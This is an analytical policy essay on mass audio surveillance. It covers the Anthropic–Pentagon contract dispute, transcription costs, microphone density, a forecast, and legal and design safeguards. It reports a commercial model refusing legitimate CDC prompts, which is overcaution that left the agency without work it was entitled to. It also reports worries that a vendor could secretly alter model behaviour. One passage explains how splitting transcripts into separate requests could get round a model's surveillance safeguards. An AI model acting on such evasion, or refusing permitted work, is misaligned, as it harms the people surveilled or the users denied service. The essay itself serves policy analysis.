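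The government now has a better argument, that Anthropic could quietly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, reports that the government raised the possibility of undisclosed guardrails at a hearing in July. Language models are hard to inspect, and no test can cover every request that a soldier or analyst might make. Built-in refusals also caused trouble for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts and the agency needed a version suited to its work. Two of the appeals judges found this kind of worry persuasive at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box".

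This argument applies to every supplier, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. The government distinguished Anthropic on the basis of "trust", but the memo's evidence for distrust was largely that the company had aired the dispute in the press. Anthropic's open refusal to sign is also weak evidence that it planned sabotage, because a saboteur could more easily have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then changed the model in secret.

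The comparison with OpenAI makes the Pentagon's position harder to defend. If Ball described the deal correctly, OpenAI kept the ability to have its system refuse requests in real time. That is much closer to the danger described in Michael's memo than a clause Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, but then the risk it saw came from its relationship with Anthropic, and it could have dealt with that by buying from another company.

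### Whether private companies should set such limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that an army can't plan properly if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. Another objection is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

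The best evidence for Thayer's side is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two restrictions. Nobody would want to negotiate with a vendor while a missile was in the air, but collecting and searching a population's conversations takes months of preparation, which leaves time to ask a judge or Congress.

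Ball replies that "all lawful use" is itself an unusual contract term. Missile contracts don't include a clause letting the buyer use the missile for anything lawful. The term also leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice the administration decides until a court stops it, and someone secretly recorded in the street may never get to court.

Ball also points out that "surveillance" has a narrower meaning in national security law than in ordinary speech. Agencies can buy Americans' location data from companies, and in many areas of the law this doesn't count as surveillance. Until recently, analysts had time to study such data only for important targets. Agencies could use the same loophole to obtain speech if companies began selling lawfully recorded conversations, and people have already sold recordings of their calls through the app Neon.

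The democratic objection seems right about who should make rules for the whole country. Amodei largely agrees, since he calls in his essay for new civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. But that doesn't oblige a company to sell its product for every use Congress hasn't banned. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which left Anthropic with much less power than a veto. The objection would be stronger if no substitute existed.

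### What a refusal can achieve against conversation capture

Substitutes for Claude do exist for conversation capture. Claude would mainly be useful for the last stage, in which a language model reads transcripts and answers questions about them. An agency can download capable software for the earlier stages. OpenAI released the speech recognition model Whisper in 2022, and Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages, in 2025. Once an agency has a copy of either model, the company that released it cannot see what the agency transcribes or stop the agency from using it.

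An agency can also do much of the work with language models it downloads and runs itself. Polok and colleagues tested the small model Dixtral on meetings recorded from a distance, and it did about as well as one of Google's commercial models.

The computing also appears affordable, based on a rough calculation. A million hours of talk contains about nine billion words. One graphics processor running a small model on many transcripts at once could realistically process 5,000 words a second, which would take about three weeks.

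A refusal by a leading supplier would make the results of surveillance somewhat worse. Its models are likely to be better at slang, hints and less common languages, where mistakes can put the wrong person under suspicion. But weaker software could probably still find the few recordings about a protest.

Anthropic had the most leverage to refuse the Pentagon in early 2026, when, according to Ball, Claude was the only language model available on classified systems. Even then, the Pentagon gave itself only six months to replace it.

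Anthropic would also have struggled to detect a violation. Lin wrote in the order that the restriction was "a purely contractual limit". The government version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. After journalists exposed Unit 8200's surveillance, Microsoft could disable the unit's services. But Anthropic would have needed a leak to learn of a violation, and could then only have gone to court or withheld its next model.

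The clause was also narrow. It protected Americans, but the same policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The NSA could have used Claude to search every call in the Bahamas without clearly violating the clause. The clause also did not bind a city police force, which would be subject to whatever terms it had accepted.

Safeguards inside the model, like those Ball attributes to OpenAI, avoid some of these problems because nobody outside has to monitor its use. But they depend on the model recognising mass surveillance from only a small part of it. A request to summarise one conversation between two friends looks much the same whether the user has one transcript or ten million. An agency could use software to send the transcripts separately and combine the answers. Checks on the whole account could catch this, but only if the supplier can see the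 account's activity.

Anthropic's refusal turned a hypothetical legal gap into a public controversy, and it may have pushed OpenAI to tighten its terms. Whether other companies copy Anthropic depends partly on the courts. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns that the September ruling leaves American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and few smaller suppliers could survive a comparable loss.

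Companies that control microphones or stored recordings can obstruct mass capture more effectively than companies that sell language models. An agency that loses access to Claude can install another model, but it can't easily replace the phones, smart speakers and note-taking accounts that record people from close by. If Apple, Amazon or Otter refused to hand over audio in bulk, that would therefore matter more than Anthropic's refusal, although a court could order them to comply.

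## Where mass capture is feasible, and a forecast

The systems already in use give the best clues to where mass capture could happen next. The table compares the main ones.

| System | Who owns the microphone | Distance from the speaker | What the operator keeps | Who can search it | What has limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShotSpotter | The company | Usually far more than 5 m | All sound for 24 or 30 hours, clips of possible gunfire indefinitely | Company staff; police get clips | Sensor placement, company policy |
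| Orléans sensors (ended) | The city or its contractor | Several metres | Nothing after 64 milliseconds | Nobody | Data protection law |
| New Jersey trains (ended) | The transit agency | A few metres | Sound for 30 days | The agency | Public objections |
| Amazon Echo | The household | A few metres | Commands and false wakes, unless the customer opts out | The customer and Amazon; police with a warrant | The wake word, lawsuits |
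| Otter | People in the meeting | Usually under 1 m | Whole meetings, with no fixed limit | The account holder, and Otter to some extent | Lawsuits, employers' rules |
| NSA's MYSTIC | The callers | Centimetres | All calls for 30 days, excerpts for longer | NSA analysts | A shortage of listeners, leaks |
| Unit 8200 | The callers | Centimetres | Calls for about a month, sometimes longer | Israeli officers | Microsoft's withdrawal, probably only briefly |
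| American prison phones | The prison or its contractor | Centimetres | Calls, often for years | Prison staff, contractors, prosecutors | Rules on lawyers' calls |
| Anhui voice database | The police | Centimetres | Voice samples, with no known limit | The police | Mainly accuracy |

The systems that transcribe whole conversations all have microphones close to people's mouths. Nobody has shown that any of the street systems transcribes speech. The difference is due partly to distance and partly to what the operators want. Otter's customers pay for transcripts, which a city that buys gunshot detection has little use for.

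New Jersey's trains, the NSA and Unit 8200 all kept sound for about a month, despite their very different purposes.

### What transcription costs

Transcription is now so cheap that price would hardly deter a government or a large company. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* compares dozens of services. One of the cheaper ones, OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 Turbo running on Groq's servers, costs $0.67 per 1,000 minutes, or about $0.04 an hour. It gets 4.6 percent of words wrong in tests using mostly fairly clear recordings.

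Ten thousand microphones running continuously produce 87.6 million hours of audio a year, which would cost about $3.5 million to transcribe at that price.

The cost of transcribing everything a population says depends on how much people talk. Rajalakshmi (2026) interviewed the psychologist Matthias Mehl for *Are we talking less?*. His team counted the words of about 2,200 people in 22 studies between 2005 and 2019 and found that they spoke about 12,700 words a day, or 85 minutes at 150 words a minute. At that rate, a million people would produce 517 million hours of speech a year, which would cost about $21 million to transcribe. That is close to the earlier estimate for Otter's first billion meetings.

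The estimate of speaking time is rough. The participants were mostly American, and their daily word count was falling by 338 each year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* gives a lower figure, 11,900 words, for 2019. But people may talk more slowly than 150 words a minute. In *Investigating Gray and White Matter Structural Substrates of Sex Differences*, men averaged 109 words a minute and women 123. At the men's speed, 12,700 words would take almost two hours, and the yearly cost would be about $28 million.

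Transcription prices vary more than speaking time does. OpenRouter's *Whisper Large V3 Turbo* lists the same model at about one cent an hour. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) lists a more accurate service, which also labels the speakers, at $0.10 an hour until the end of the year. Live transcription costs up to $17 per 1,000 minutes, or about $1 an hour, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but an operator building an archive can wait for the text.

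| Price per hour of sound | 10,000 microphones, always on | All speech of a million people |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 (OpenRouter) | $0.9 million | $5.6 million |
| $0.04 (Whisper on Groq) | $3.5 million | $21 million |
| $0.10 (Microsoft) | $8.8 million | $52 million |
| $1.02 (most expensive live service) | $89 million | $527 million |

Storage adds little to the cost. Compressed speech takes up about 7 megabytes an hour, so a year of talk from a million people would fill about 3,700 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping it for a year would cost about $900,000. Storing the transcripts for a year would take only 26 terabytes and cost about $6,000.

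A language model could also read all of it quite cheaply. At the 5,000 words a second assumed earlier for a small model, 30 graphics processors could read the year's 4.6 trillion words in about a year. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost around $500,000. A better model might cost ten times as much, and an agency that kept asking new questions would have to pay for repeated readings.

The total is about $22 per person per year. For the whole United States it would be about $7.5 billion, less than a tenth of what the federal government spends on intelligence. The FBI's 2005 backlog of unreviewed recordings would now cost about $28,000 to transcribe.

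But these prices are for fairly clear speech. NTT's lightweight system for distant conversation needed two and a half hours to process one hour of sound. On a processor rented for $2 an hour, that would cost $5 per hour of sound, or about $440 million a year for 10,000 locations. An operator could save money by using faster software and skipping silence. Even so, bad sound could make transcription many times more expensive as well as less accurate.

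### How many microphones a square kilometre needs

For open ground, a simple estimate is:

microphones needed = area / (π × range²)

A microphone that picks up usable speech within 5 metres covers about 79 square metres. Dividing a square kilometre by that area gives about 12,700 microphones, but covering every spot would take about 15,400, because their circular ranges must overlap to avoid leaving gaps.

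Noise determines whether 5 metres is realistic. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) tested transcription systems on single voices in simulated rooms, at an average distance of about 4 metres. The 15 leading systems averaged a 4.4 percent error rate on clean speech recorded up close. In the simulated rooms, their average error rate was 10 percent when the voice was at least 14 decibels louder than the noise, 21 percent when it was 8 to 12 decibels louder, and 41 percent when it was between 2 decibels quieter and 6 decibels louder.

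The next table uses the same illustrative sound levels as the earlier calculation for street microphones.

| Range | Microphones per square kilometre | Signal-to-noise ratio, busy street | Signal-to-noise ratio, quiet night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 318,000 | 0 dB | +20 dB |
| 2 m | 80,000 | -6 dB | +14 dB |
| 5 m | 12,700 | -14 dB | +6 dB |
| 10 m | 3,200 | -20 dB | 0 dB |
| 20 m | 800 | -26 dB | -6 dB |

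On a quiet night, a voice 5 metres from a microphone would stand out from the background noise about as much as voices at the upper end of the hardest range that Saini and colleagues tested. The transcript would probably have many mistakes but still reveal the subject of a conversation, and the weaker echo outdoors might make it more accurate. On a busy street, the voice would have to be within half a metre of a microphone to stand out as much, so mass capture would require more than a million microphones per square kilometre.

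An experiment beside a campus road in Atlanta also suggests that street sound is hard to interpret. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise*, trained software to tell whether a pedestrian was within 6 metres of a recorder. Its balanced accuracy was 69 percent, where guessing would give 50. Many of the pedestrians were presumably silent, so the result is only weak evidence about transcription, but software that often can't tell whether a pedestrian is nearby is far from being able to follow conversations.

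Gunshot sensors are far too sparse. The San Francisco Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report* (2021) gives a density of 20 to 25 per square mile, or about 8 to 10 per square kilometre. Covering the ground at a range of 5 metres would take at least 1,300 times as many. (The earlier estimate of a hundred times as many assumed a range of 20 metres.)

SoundThinking (2026) says ShotSpotter covers more than 1,100 square miles. At San Francisco's sensor density, that would mean 22,000 to 27,500 sensors. If each could pick up speech within 5 metres, together they would cover about two square kilometres. The real area must be smaller, because the highest sensors are more than 5 metres above the mouth of someone standing directly underneath.

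The microphones themselves would be fairly cheap. *SONYC* (2018) describes a noise sensor for New York streets with about $80 of parts, so the parts for 12,700 sensors in one square kilometre would cost about $1 million. Transcribing all their sound at $0.04 an hour would cost another $4.5 million a year, about eight times what San Francisco's police expected to pay each year for ShotSpotter. These figures don't include installation, power or repairs.

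### Microphones that people carry

Covering an area with fixed microphones is a wasteful way to capture conversation, because most of the area is empty most of the time. A district with 10,000 people per square kilometre also has roughly 10,000 phones per square kilometre, and people usually keep their phones near them. Covering a park of 10,000 square metres would take 127 fixed microphones, and nearly all of them would be out of range of two friends talking there, but each friend probably has a phone within a metre.

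Most phones aren't recording, though, and a pocket muffles sound. What matters is how many people carry something that records by default:

chance that someone is recording = 1 - (1 - p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of people with such a device, and n is the number of people close enough to pick up the conversation. If 1 percent of people had one, a conversation with ten people in range would have about a 10 percent chance of being recorded by at least one device. If 5 percent had one, the chance would be about 40 percent. The formula assumes that owners are spread evenly, so its estimate will be too low in a technology company's canteen and too high in a village pub.

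Smart glasses are still rare. EssilorLuxottica had sold about nine million pairs by the end of 2025, roughly one for every 900 people in the world, and they don't record by default. But a popular pendant or pair of glasses could make conversations in cafés much easier to capture, even if cities installed no microphones.

### The forecast

The forecast is about whether routine mass transcription will happen somewhere in the world. It counts as happening if one organisation transcribes the talk of at least 100,000 people in a month, without having selected them individually, and continues for at least three months. The organisation must also keep the text for at least a day in a form it could search. Commands to a device don't count. Official documents, court findings or detailed reporting must establish all this by the deadline, so a programme that is still secret then doesn't count.

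The percentages are the author's subjective estimates. The estimates for streets and crowds cover only fixed microphones, since a wearable recorder that passed the test at home would also pick up talk outdoors. They also exclude police body cameras, which officers usually switch on for particular encounters.

| Setting | Main thing missing | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and online meetings | Nothing | 99% | 99% |
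| Prison calls | Public figures on how many people contractors transcribe | 95% | 99% |
| Workplaces, outside meetings and appointments | Acceptance by staff | 55% | 80% |
| Vehicles and transit | Evidence that an operator keeps the text | 65% | 85% |
| Homes | Enough people with always-on recorders | 60% | 80% |
| Shops, at the counter | A large chain willing to do it | 70% | 85% |
| Quiet streets | Thousands of microphones per square kilometre | 3% | 8% |
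| Crowds | Software that can separate distant voices | 1% | 4% |

**Calls and online meetings** almost certainly pass the test already. Otter alone has millions of users and keeps their transcripts. The remaining 1 percent is for the possibility that the existing evidence does not meet some detail of the definition.

**Prison calls** probably pass too, since contractors transcribe them in bulk. Talk in cells and exercise yards is much harder to transcribe because of echo and overlapping voices, and has perhaps a 10 percent chance of passing by 2031.

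**Workplaces** already use mass transcription through medical scribes such as Abridge. The estimate in the table covers other workplace talk, such as conversations in a warehouse or at a desk. The technology is mostly ready, since one device can produce a good transcript of an office meeting and headsets would work better. But an employer would need a reason to want all that talk, and in Europe it would have trouble relying on its employees' consent.

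**Vehicles** are small, so a microphone is never far from the passengers. The car company that sends passengers' conversations to Gemini may already pass the test, but it isn't clear how many people this covers or how long anyone keeps the text. Many of Maryland's buses were recording sound in 2016, so transcription there might need only new software, but the results could be poor because buses are noisier than cars.

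**Home** conversations are hard to capture with a single device across the room, as the CHiME-6 dinner party recordings showed. Always-on wearables such as Amazon's Bee wristband are closer to the people talking. The estimate mostly reflects uncertainty about how many people will buy such wearables.

**Shops** have a convenient place for a microphone at the counter, because customers stand about a metre away. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes a robot built for the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. In a laboratory test at that distance, its software got 7.2 percent of characters wrong with loud simulated background noise, compared with 7.9 percent for a hand-held microphone in the same tests. Only one person spoke, so the difference means little, but the noise was clearly manageable. A chain could justify recording to settle complaints or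 train staff. A ceiling microphone meant to capture customers talking among themselves would do much worse.

**Quiet streets** are physically possible to cover late at night, but few people talk there then, so the cost per conversation is very high. The most likely exception is a place like Zhongshan, where police have already asked for street recorders. Police there might install them only at a few entrances and squares, which 100,000 people could pass in a month.

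**Crowds** make current software fail in a different way, because the background noise is itself speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports tests on sentences replayed in a room with a distant microphone and several people talking in the background. The systems got 38.7 to 94.9 percent of the words wrong, mostly by leaving them out. Lip-reading helped at the CHiME-9 tables, but the camera there was at most two metres away.

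These are chances of it happening anywhere at all. The chance for a particular city, shop or employer is much lower.

### What would change the estimates

| Setting | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and online meetings | A supplier publishes how many people it transcribes | Courts force suppliers to delete text within a day |
| Prison calls | Contracts show statewide transcription | Regulators or courts stop routine transcription |
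| Workplaces | A large employer gives staff recording badges or headsets | Regulators fine an early adopter |
| Vehicles and transit | A carmaker confirms that it keeps transcripts of passengers | Cars analyse speech on board and keep nothing |
| Homes | An always-on recorder sells more than a million units | Recorders keep text where only the owner can read it |
| Shops | A chain puts up signs about recording at the counter | Customers win lawsuits over counter recordings |
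| Quiet streets | A city orders thousands of microphones at head height | More countries adopt France's position on street sound |
| Crowds | Error rates below 30 percent at 10 metres without lip-reading | Several more competitions without much progress |

A tender for sensors that send only "features" of the sound should also raise the estimate for streets or workplaces somewhat. Features are numerical summaries that software uses to recognise events, and vendors may present them as a private alternative to recordings. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) cites an earlier project, Kirigami, which recovered speech from common types of features with an average word error rate of 44 percent. That may be accurate enough to reveal what people were talking about, so independent testers would need to check how much speech could be recovered before a city relied on a vendor's privacy claim.

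### Noise and false alarms

Noise is the main reason the outdoor estimates are low, but it offers little protection at a shop counter or in a car. It could also make mass capture more dangerous, because an archive from a noisy street could contain sentences that nobody said. Saini and colleagues found that some systems invented text when the noise was loud, sometimes so much that the error rate exceeded 100 percent.

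False alarms are less of an obstacle than they seem. Suppose ten people in a city of a million are planning violence, and software scans everyone's transcripts each day. If it catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it will produce about 1,000 false alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, about 21 full-time reviewers could check them all. The greater burden would fall on the thousand or so innocent people whose conversations a stranger would read each day.

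False alarms matter even less to an operator who already has a target. An officer who wants an excuse to arrest someone can search that person's words for one, as sources said Israeli officers did in the West Bank.

### Encryption and public refusal

End-to-end encryption, which lets only the devices at each end decode a call, is a good defence against systems like MYSTIC because an agency that records the network can't play the calls it captures. As more calls move to encrypted apps, bulk recording by intelligence agencies should become less productive.

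But encryption protects a call only while it travels between devices, and note-takers such as Otter and Granola capture the sound at one end. It also doesn't protect two people talking in a car. Encryption should therefore shift capture from networks to devices and the companies behind them, which is why it barely changes the estimate for online meetings.

Public opposition has worked best against microphones that a public body had to defend openly. New Jersey's transit agency stopped recording sound on its trains, and Flock dropped its plan to detect distress. These cases give strong reason to doubt that any democratic city will install thousands of microphones at head height. But Maryland's buses kept recording despite objections, and opposition is much harder to organise against a device that people buy one at a time. Someone who dislikes a colleague's recording pendant can make an awkward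 complaint to the colleague or leave.

### Easier sources than speech

The best argument against street microphones is that governments can learn most of what they want without them. Typed messages need no transcription and usually come with a name attached. Location records, which American agencies can already buy, show who met whom.

Governments also hold a lot of unread text. On Complex Systems, McKenzie points out that American financial institutions send about four million reports of suspicious activity a year to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and that nobody reads 99.99 percent of them. These reports can reveal, for example, a person's religion through their donations. A language model could already read them all, without new microphones or a new vote.

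Microphones would add the most to surveillance of people who avoid writing things down, such as the organisers of a banned protest. If they also left their phones at home and met in a park, their messages and location records would not reveal what they said. But a government could follow them with one directional microphone or recruit one of them as an informant, and either would be far cheaper than covering the park with microphones.

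## The governance options compared

Calls, workplaces, vehicles, shops and homes are the likeliest places for mass capture, so rules that cover only street microphones would miss most of it. Five questions help to compare the alternatives:

- Does the rule reach the state, companies and people who wear recorders?
- Can outsiders check that operators follow it?
- Does it still work after a software update?
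- What does it cost legitimate uses, such as captions and medical notes?
- Who enforces it?

### Treating transcription as interception

Congress could end the uncertainty about unread transcripts with a one-sentence amendment to the Wiretap Act that counts turning speech into text or another searchable form as acquiring it, even if nobody looks at the result. The pending *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) takes a similar approach to searches. It defines a "query" of intelligence data as a retrieval by "manual or automated means", so an agency couldn't avoid the bill's limits by having software do the searching.

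The change would bind police, companies and wearers alike, because the Act already does. It would also still apply after software updates. If a vendor added transcription to a gunshot detector, the update could make the sensor unlawful.

But the Act's other limits would remain, so the amendment would do little about loud talk at a bus stop or an Otter user's own meetings. It would also need an exception for live captions, perhaps limited to text that disappears within a minute and that nobody can search. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a device had deleted the text.

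### Banning speech capture in public places

Schneier suggests prohibiting mass spying outright. France has come close to doing this for street microphones. Inspectors can enforce a ban on street microphones fairly easily because they can look for the microphone, and a software update can't add one to a device that lacks it. Many cameras already contain microphones, though, so a ban would have to require operators to remove or disconnect them.

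A ban that applied to everyone would prohibit far more legitimate uses, such as a journalist's street interview, a bystander's film of an arrest and a deaf person's captions. In the United States it would probably also be unconstitutional. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), a federal appeals court blocked Illinois from using its eavesdropping law against people who openly recorded police officers on duty. In 2025, another appeals court upheld an Oregon law that generally requires people to say that they are recording a face-to-face conversation. Courts may therefore accept a duty to tell people they are being recorded, even if they would reject a ban.

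Germany's criminal ban on recording private speech applies to individuals, but it is unclear whether it covers loud talk in the street. The most workable ban would cover fixed microphones that a public body or its contractor operates, and exempt recorders that someone switches on in an emergency.

### Warrants for searching stored speech

Warrant rules would apply to archives that already exist. The main American fight over such rules concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies collect foreigners' calls and messages from American providers without a court order for each target. The archive includes the calls and messages of Americans who talked to those foreigners, and the FBI can search it for those Americans without a warrant.

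In April 2026 the House voted 235–191 to renew Section 702 for three years (ABC News, 2026). The bill had no warrant requirement (The Washington Times, 2026), and the Senate did not take it up. After two short extensions, Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that surveillance continues because existing court orders stay in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives their expiry date as 17 March 2027.

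Supporters want to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes, a leading Democratic supporter, warning that early next year "it's going to be a very different 702". On 18 November, negotiators still hadn't decided whether to include the renewal in the bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

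The Government Surveillance Reform Act would renew Section 702 until April 2030 but require a warrant or similar court order before officials read the results of a search for an American or anyone in the United States. It has exceptions for emergencies, consent and cyber defence. Officials would have to log every search and attribute automated ones to the person who caused them. Attribution would be useful when officials search with AI, since one instruction could start thousands of searches. The bill would also make agencies destroy most Section 702 data within five years, which is much longer than the month for which the NSA and Unit 8200 normally kept calls.

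The same rules would suit an archive of street or transit audio. A detective could keep a recording of a robbery but would need a judge's approval to search a month of transcripts for one person's words or voiceprint. The rules should also limit warrants for everything people said near a place, because otherwise police could use those warrants instead.

The government says that more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, but that supports collecting the data and is little evidence for searching it for Americans. The FBI's published count of those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The fall shows that agencies can cut searches sharply without a warrant rule. The lower count also weakens the argument that judges couldn't handle the warrant requests, since 7,413 searches a year is about 20 a day and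 some would qualify for exceptions.

Police use of licence-plate cameras shows what can happen without such a rule. EFF's *Mass Surveillance for… Loud Music?* (2026) describes an analysis of millions of police searches of Flock's plate data. The analysis found that officers had used the data for noise complaints, background checks and checks on where schoolchildren lived. Officers would be at least as tempted to use an archive of conversations in these ways.

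However, the protection depends on nationality and location, so it wouldn't cover a foreigner in the Bahamas. Outsiders also can't inspect a secret archive, so they have to rely on the agency's own logs.

### Limits on buying recordings

An agency can avoid a warrant by buying the data. A working group commissioned by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned that nobody in the intelligence community knows precisely what information it has bought (Brennan Center, 2026). The House passed a ban on many such purchases in 2024, according to POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, but the ban did not become law.

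The Government Surveillance Reform Act revives the idea. Federal police could not pay for data linked to an American or to someone in the United States, receive it from another agency that had bought it, or use it as evidence. For recorded conversation, the bill has some gaps:

- It covers data from organisations, so an agent could apparently still pay an individual for recordings from that person's glasses.
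- It exempts data that people voluntarily made available to the general public. Voiceprints don't qualify for this exemption, but the bill says that an audio recording isn't itself biometric information. A seller might argue that loud talk in the street qualifies.
- State and local police could keep buying and would only have to publish yearly totals.

Congress could fix all three with small wording changes. The bill dates from 12 March 2026, and the tracker Modern Action lists it as still in committee.

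### Local approval, registers and contracts

Since 2016, more than 20 American cities and counties have passed laws that require police to get approval from elected officials before using surveillance equipment. San Francisco's 2019 law covers gunshot detectors and other audio equipment. It is one of the few rules that deal directly with updates, because police also need approval to use existing equipment for a new purpose. A vendor's update that added scream detection should therefore require a vote.

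The protection local laws give can be fragile. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters let police try new technology for a year before seeking approval. New York's 2020 law requires police to publish their policies but doesn't require anyone to approve them. Local laws also don't cover federal agencies, shops or people wearing microphones, and a council may approve whatever police ask for. Still, these laws hinder legitimate uses little beyond some delay.

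A public register is even cheaper. Since 2021, Amsterdam has required companies and public bodies to report sensors they place in public spaces, and it publishes them on a map. Residents can use a register to find sensors, but not to learn what the software does. For a register to be useful for microphones, each entry should state whether the device can capture speech, how long it stores sound, and when the operator last changed either.

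A city can make more detailed demands through its contract with the supplier. It could ban transcripts, require notice of every update that affects audio, reserve the right to test the sensors and set financial penalties for violations. These terms only work if the city wants to enforce them. A supplier can also refuse a buyer's request, but a determined buyer can usually go elsewhere.

Independent audits help with verification if they measure how much speech a sensor picks up, which the 2019 ShotSpotter audit did not do. An auditor could play recorded sentences at measured distances from a sensor, ask for everything the system kept, and publish the word error rate. Repeating the test after each major update would show whether the protection had changed.

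### Private lawsuits

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose facts that outsiders could not otherwise get. The public knows Amazon's internal rate of false wakes because people sued. Suits also let victims act when regulators won't.

The argument that people overuse private lawsuits is fairly strong. Website-tracking suits under California's privacy law rose from a few hundred to thousands in less than two years, according to PPC Land (2026). Many relied on a provision about pen registers, devices that log the numbers a telephone dials, to challenge ordinary tracking software. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2026), these cases typically involve "seemingly innocuous technical violations". In Illinois, the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints.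 The state responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award, however many times a company scanned them.

California's legislature first proposed a much cruder solution. The original Senate Bill 690 would have blocked wiretap and recording claims too, whenever a company had a "commercial business purpose", according to Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026). The state Senate passed it 35–0 in June 2025. Law Firm Alliance's *SB 690 Moves Forward Amid Surge in California CIPA Website Tracking Lawsuits* reports that opponents asked whether a company could then secretly switch on a device's microphone. Their fear was reasonable, since Otter could easily describe its recording as commercial.

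The Assembly narrowed California's SB 690 in July 2026. In the final version, only the state attorney general can bring pen-register claims over websites and apps, but private parties can still sue over recorded speech. The bill passed on 28 August (Fenwick, *California Legislature Passes SB 690, Narrowing Private Rights of Action Under CIPA*), and GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) lists it as signed. This seems a good compromise because it removes many weak claims and keeps the ones that matter for microphones.

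A law that only an attorney general can enforce can still lead to large settlements. Texas's biometric law, which covers voiceprints, works this way, and the state obtained about $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 and about the same from Google in 2025, although the Google settlement also covered other claims. Both sums are many times larger than the Siri and Google Assistant settlements. But enforcement depends on who holds the office, and an attorney general is unlikely to sue the state's own police.

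### Bills on wearable recorders

California came close to passing a law on wearable recorders in 2026. Senate Bill 1130 would have made it a crime to use one to record people without their explicit consent in parts of a business where they could reasonably expect privacy. Workplace Privacy Report gives the maximum penalty as a year in jail and a $1,500 fine. From 2028, manufacturers would also have had to include a light or other signal to show when a device is recording video or audio. The bill would have banned products that hide the signal.

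Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Austin (2026) reports in *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* that Newsom thought the definition of a wearable recorder was too broad and noted that California already bans secret recording in private spaces. Legislators could easily narrow the definition. The second objection is only partly convincing, because a ban on secret recording doesn't require manufacturers to warn anyone.

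The bill also fit poorly with one of its own examples. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described men who film themselves approaching women on beaches and on nights out, but PPC Land pointed out that the bill did not apply to streets or parks.

Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 would apply everywhere (PetaPixel, *Smart Glasses in Pennsylvania May Soon Legally Require a Visible Recording Light*, June 2026). Its main clause, as quoted by Gizmodo, prohibits recording people without their knowledge if the device has no working light. A wearer with a working light would comply with the bill even when recording someone speaking behind them, but Pennsylvania's existing law would still require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. LexisNexis reports that Louisiana legislators have also introduced a bill on wearable devices.

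Rules for manufacturers look more promising than rules for wearers, because police can't check every pair of glasses in a café. A pendant could keep only its wearer's words by default. The wearer's voice is by far the loudest at the microphone, so it should be fairly easy to pick out. People with serious memory loss would need an exception, since they often need to remember what the other person said.

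### Switches, buffers and on-device processing

On-device processing doesn't stop the transcript from leaving the device, and a company can remove the feature with an update, as Amazon did in 2025. It works best if the device also deletes the transcript or encrypts it so that only the owner can read it.

A short rolling buffer is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the memory needed for ten seconds of uncompressed speech, about 320 kilobytes, could hold the transcript of more than six hours of conversation. A ten-second limit therefore has to cover text as well as sound, and even a sensor with very little memory could break it.

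Hardware switches survive updates much better. The microphone button on an Amazon Echo cuts power to the microphones, and many Apple laptops disconnect the microphone when the lid closes. An engineer can open one device and check the circuit. But the owner has to use the switch, and a visitor or someone walking under a city microphone may never be able to.

### Sensors that remove speech

A gunshot detector or a noise meter doesn't need anyone's words, so its designers can try to destroy them before storage. The simplest way is deletion. Sage Continuum's *Speech Redaction at the Edge* describes a sensor for identifying birds:

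1. The microphone passes sound to temporary memory.
2. Software gives each 0.48-second frame a score for how much it resembles speech.
3. The sensor replaces the speech with silence.
4. Other software looks for birds in what remains.
5. The sensor publishes when it removed speech and for how long, which gives outsiders something to check.

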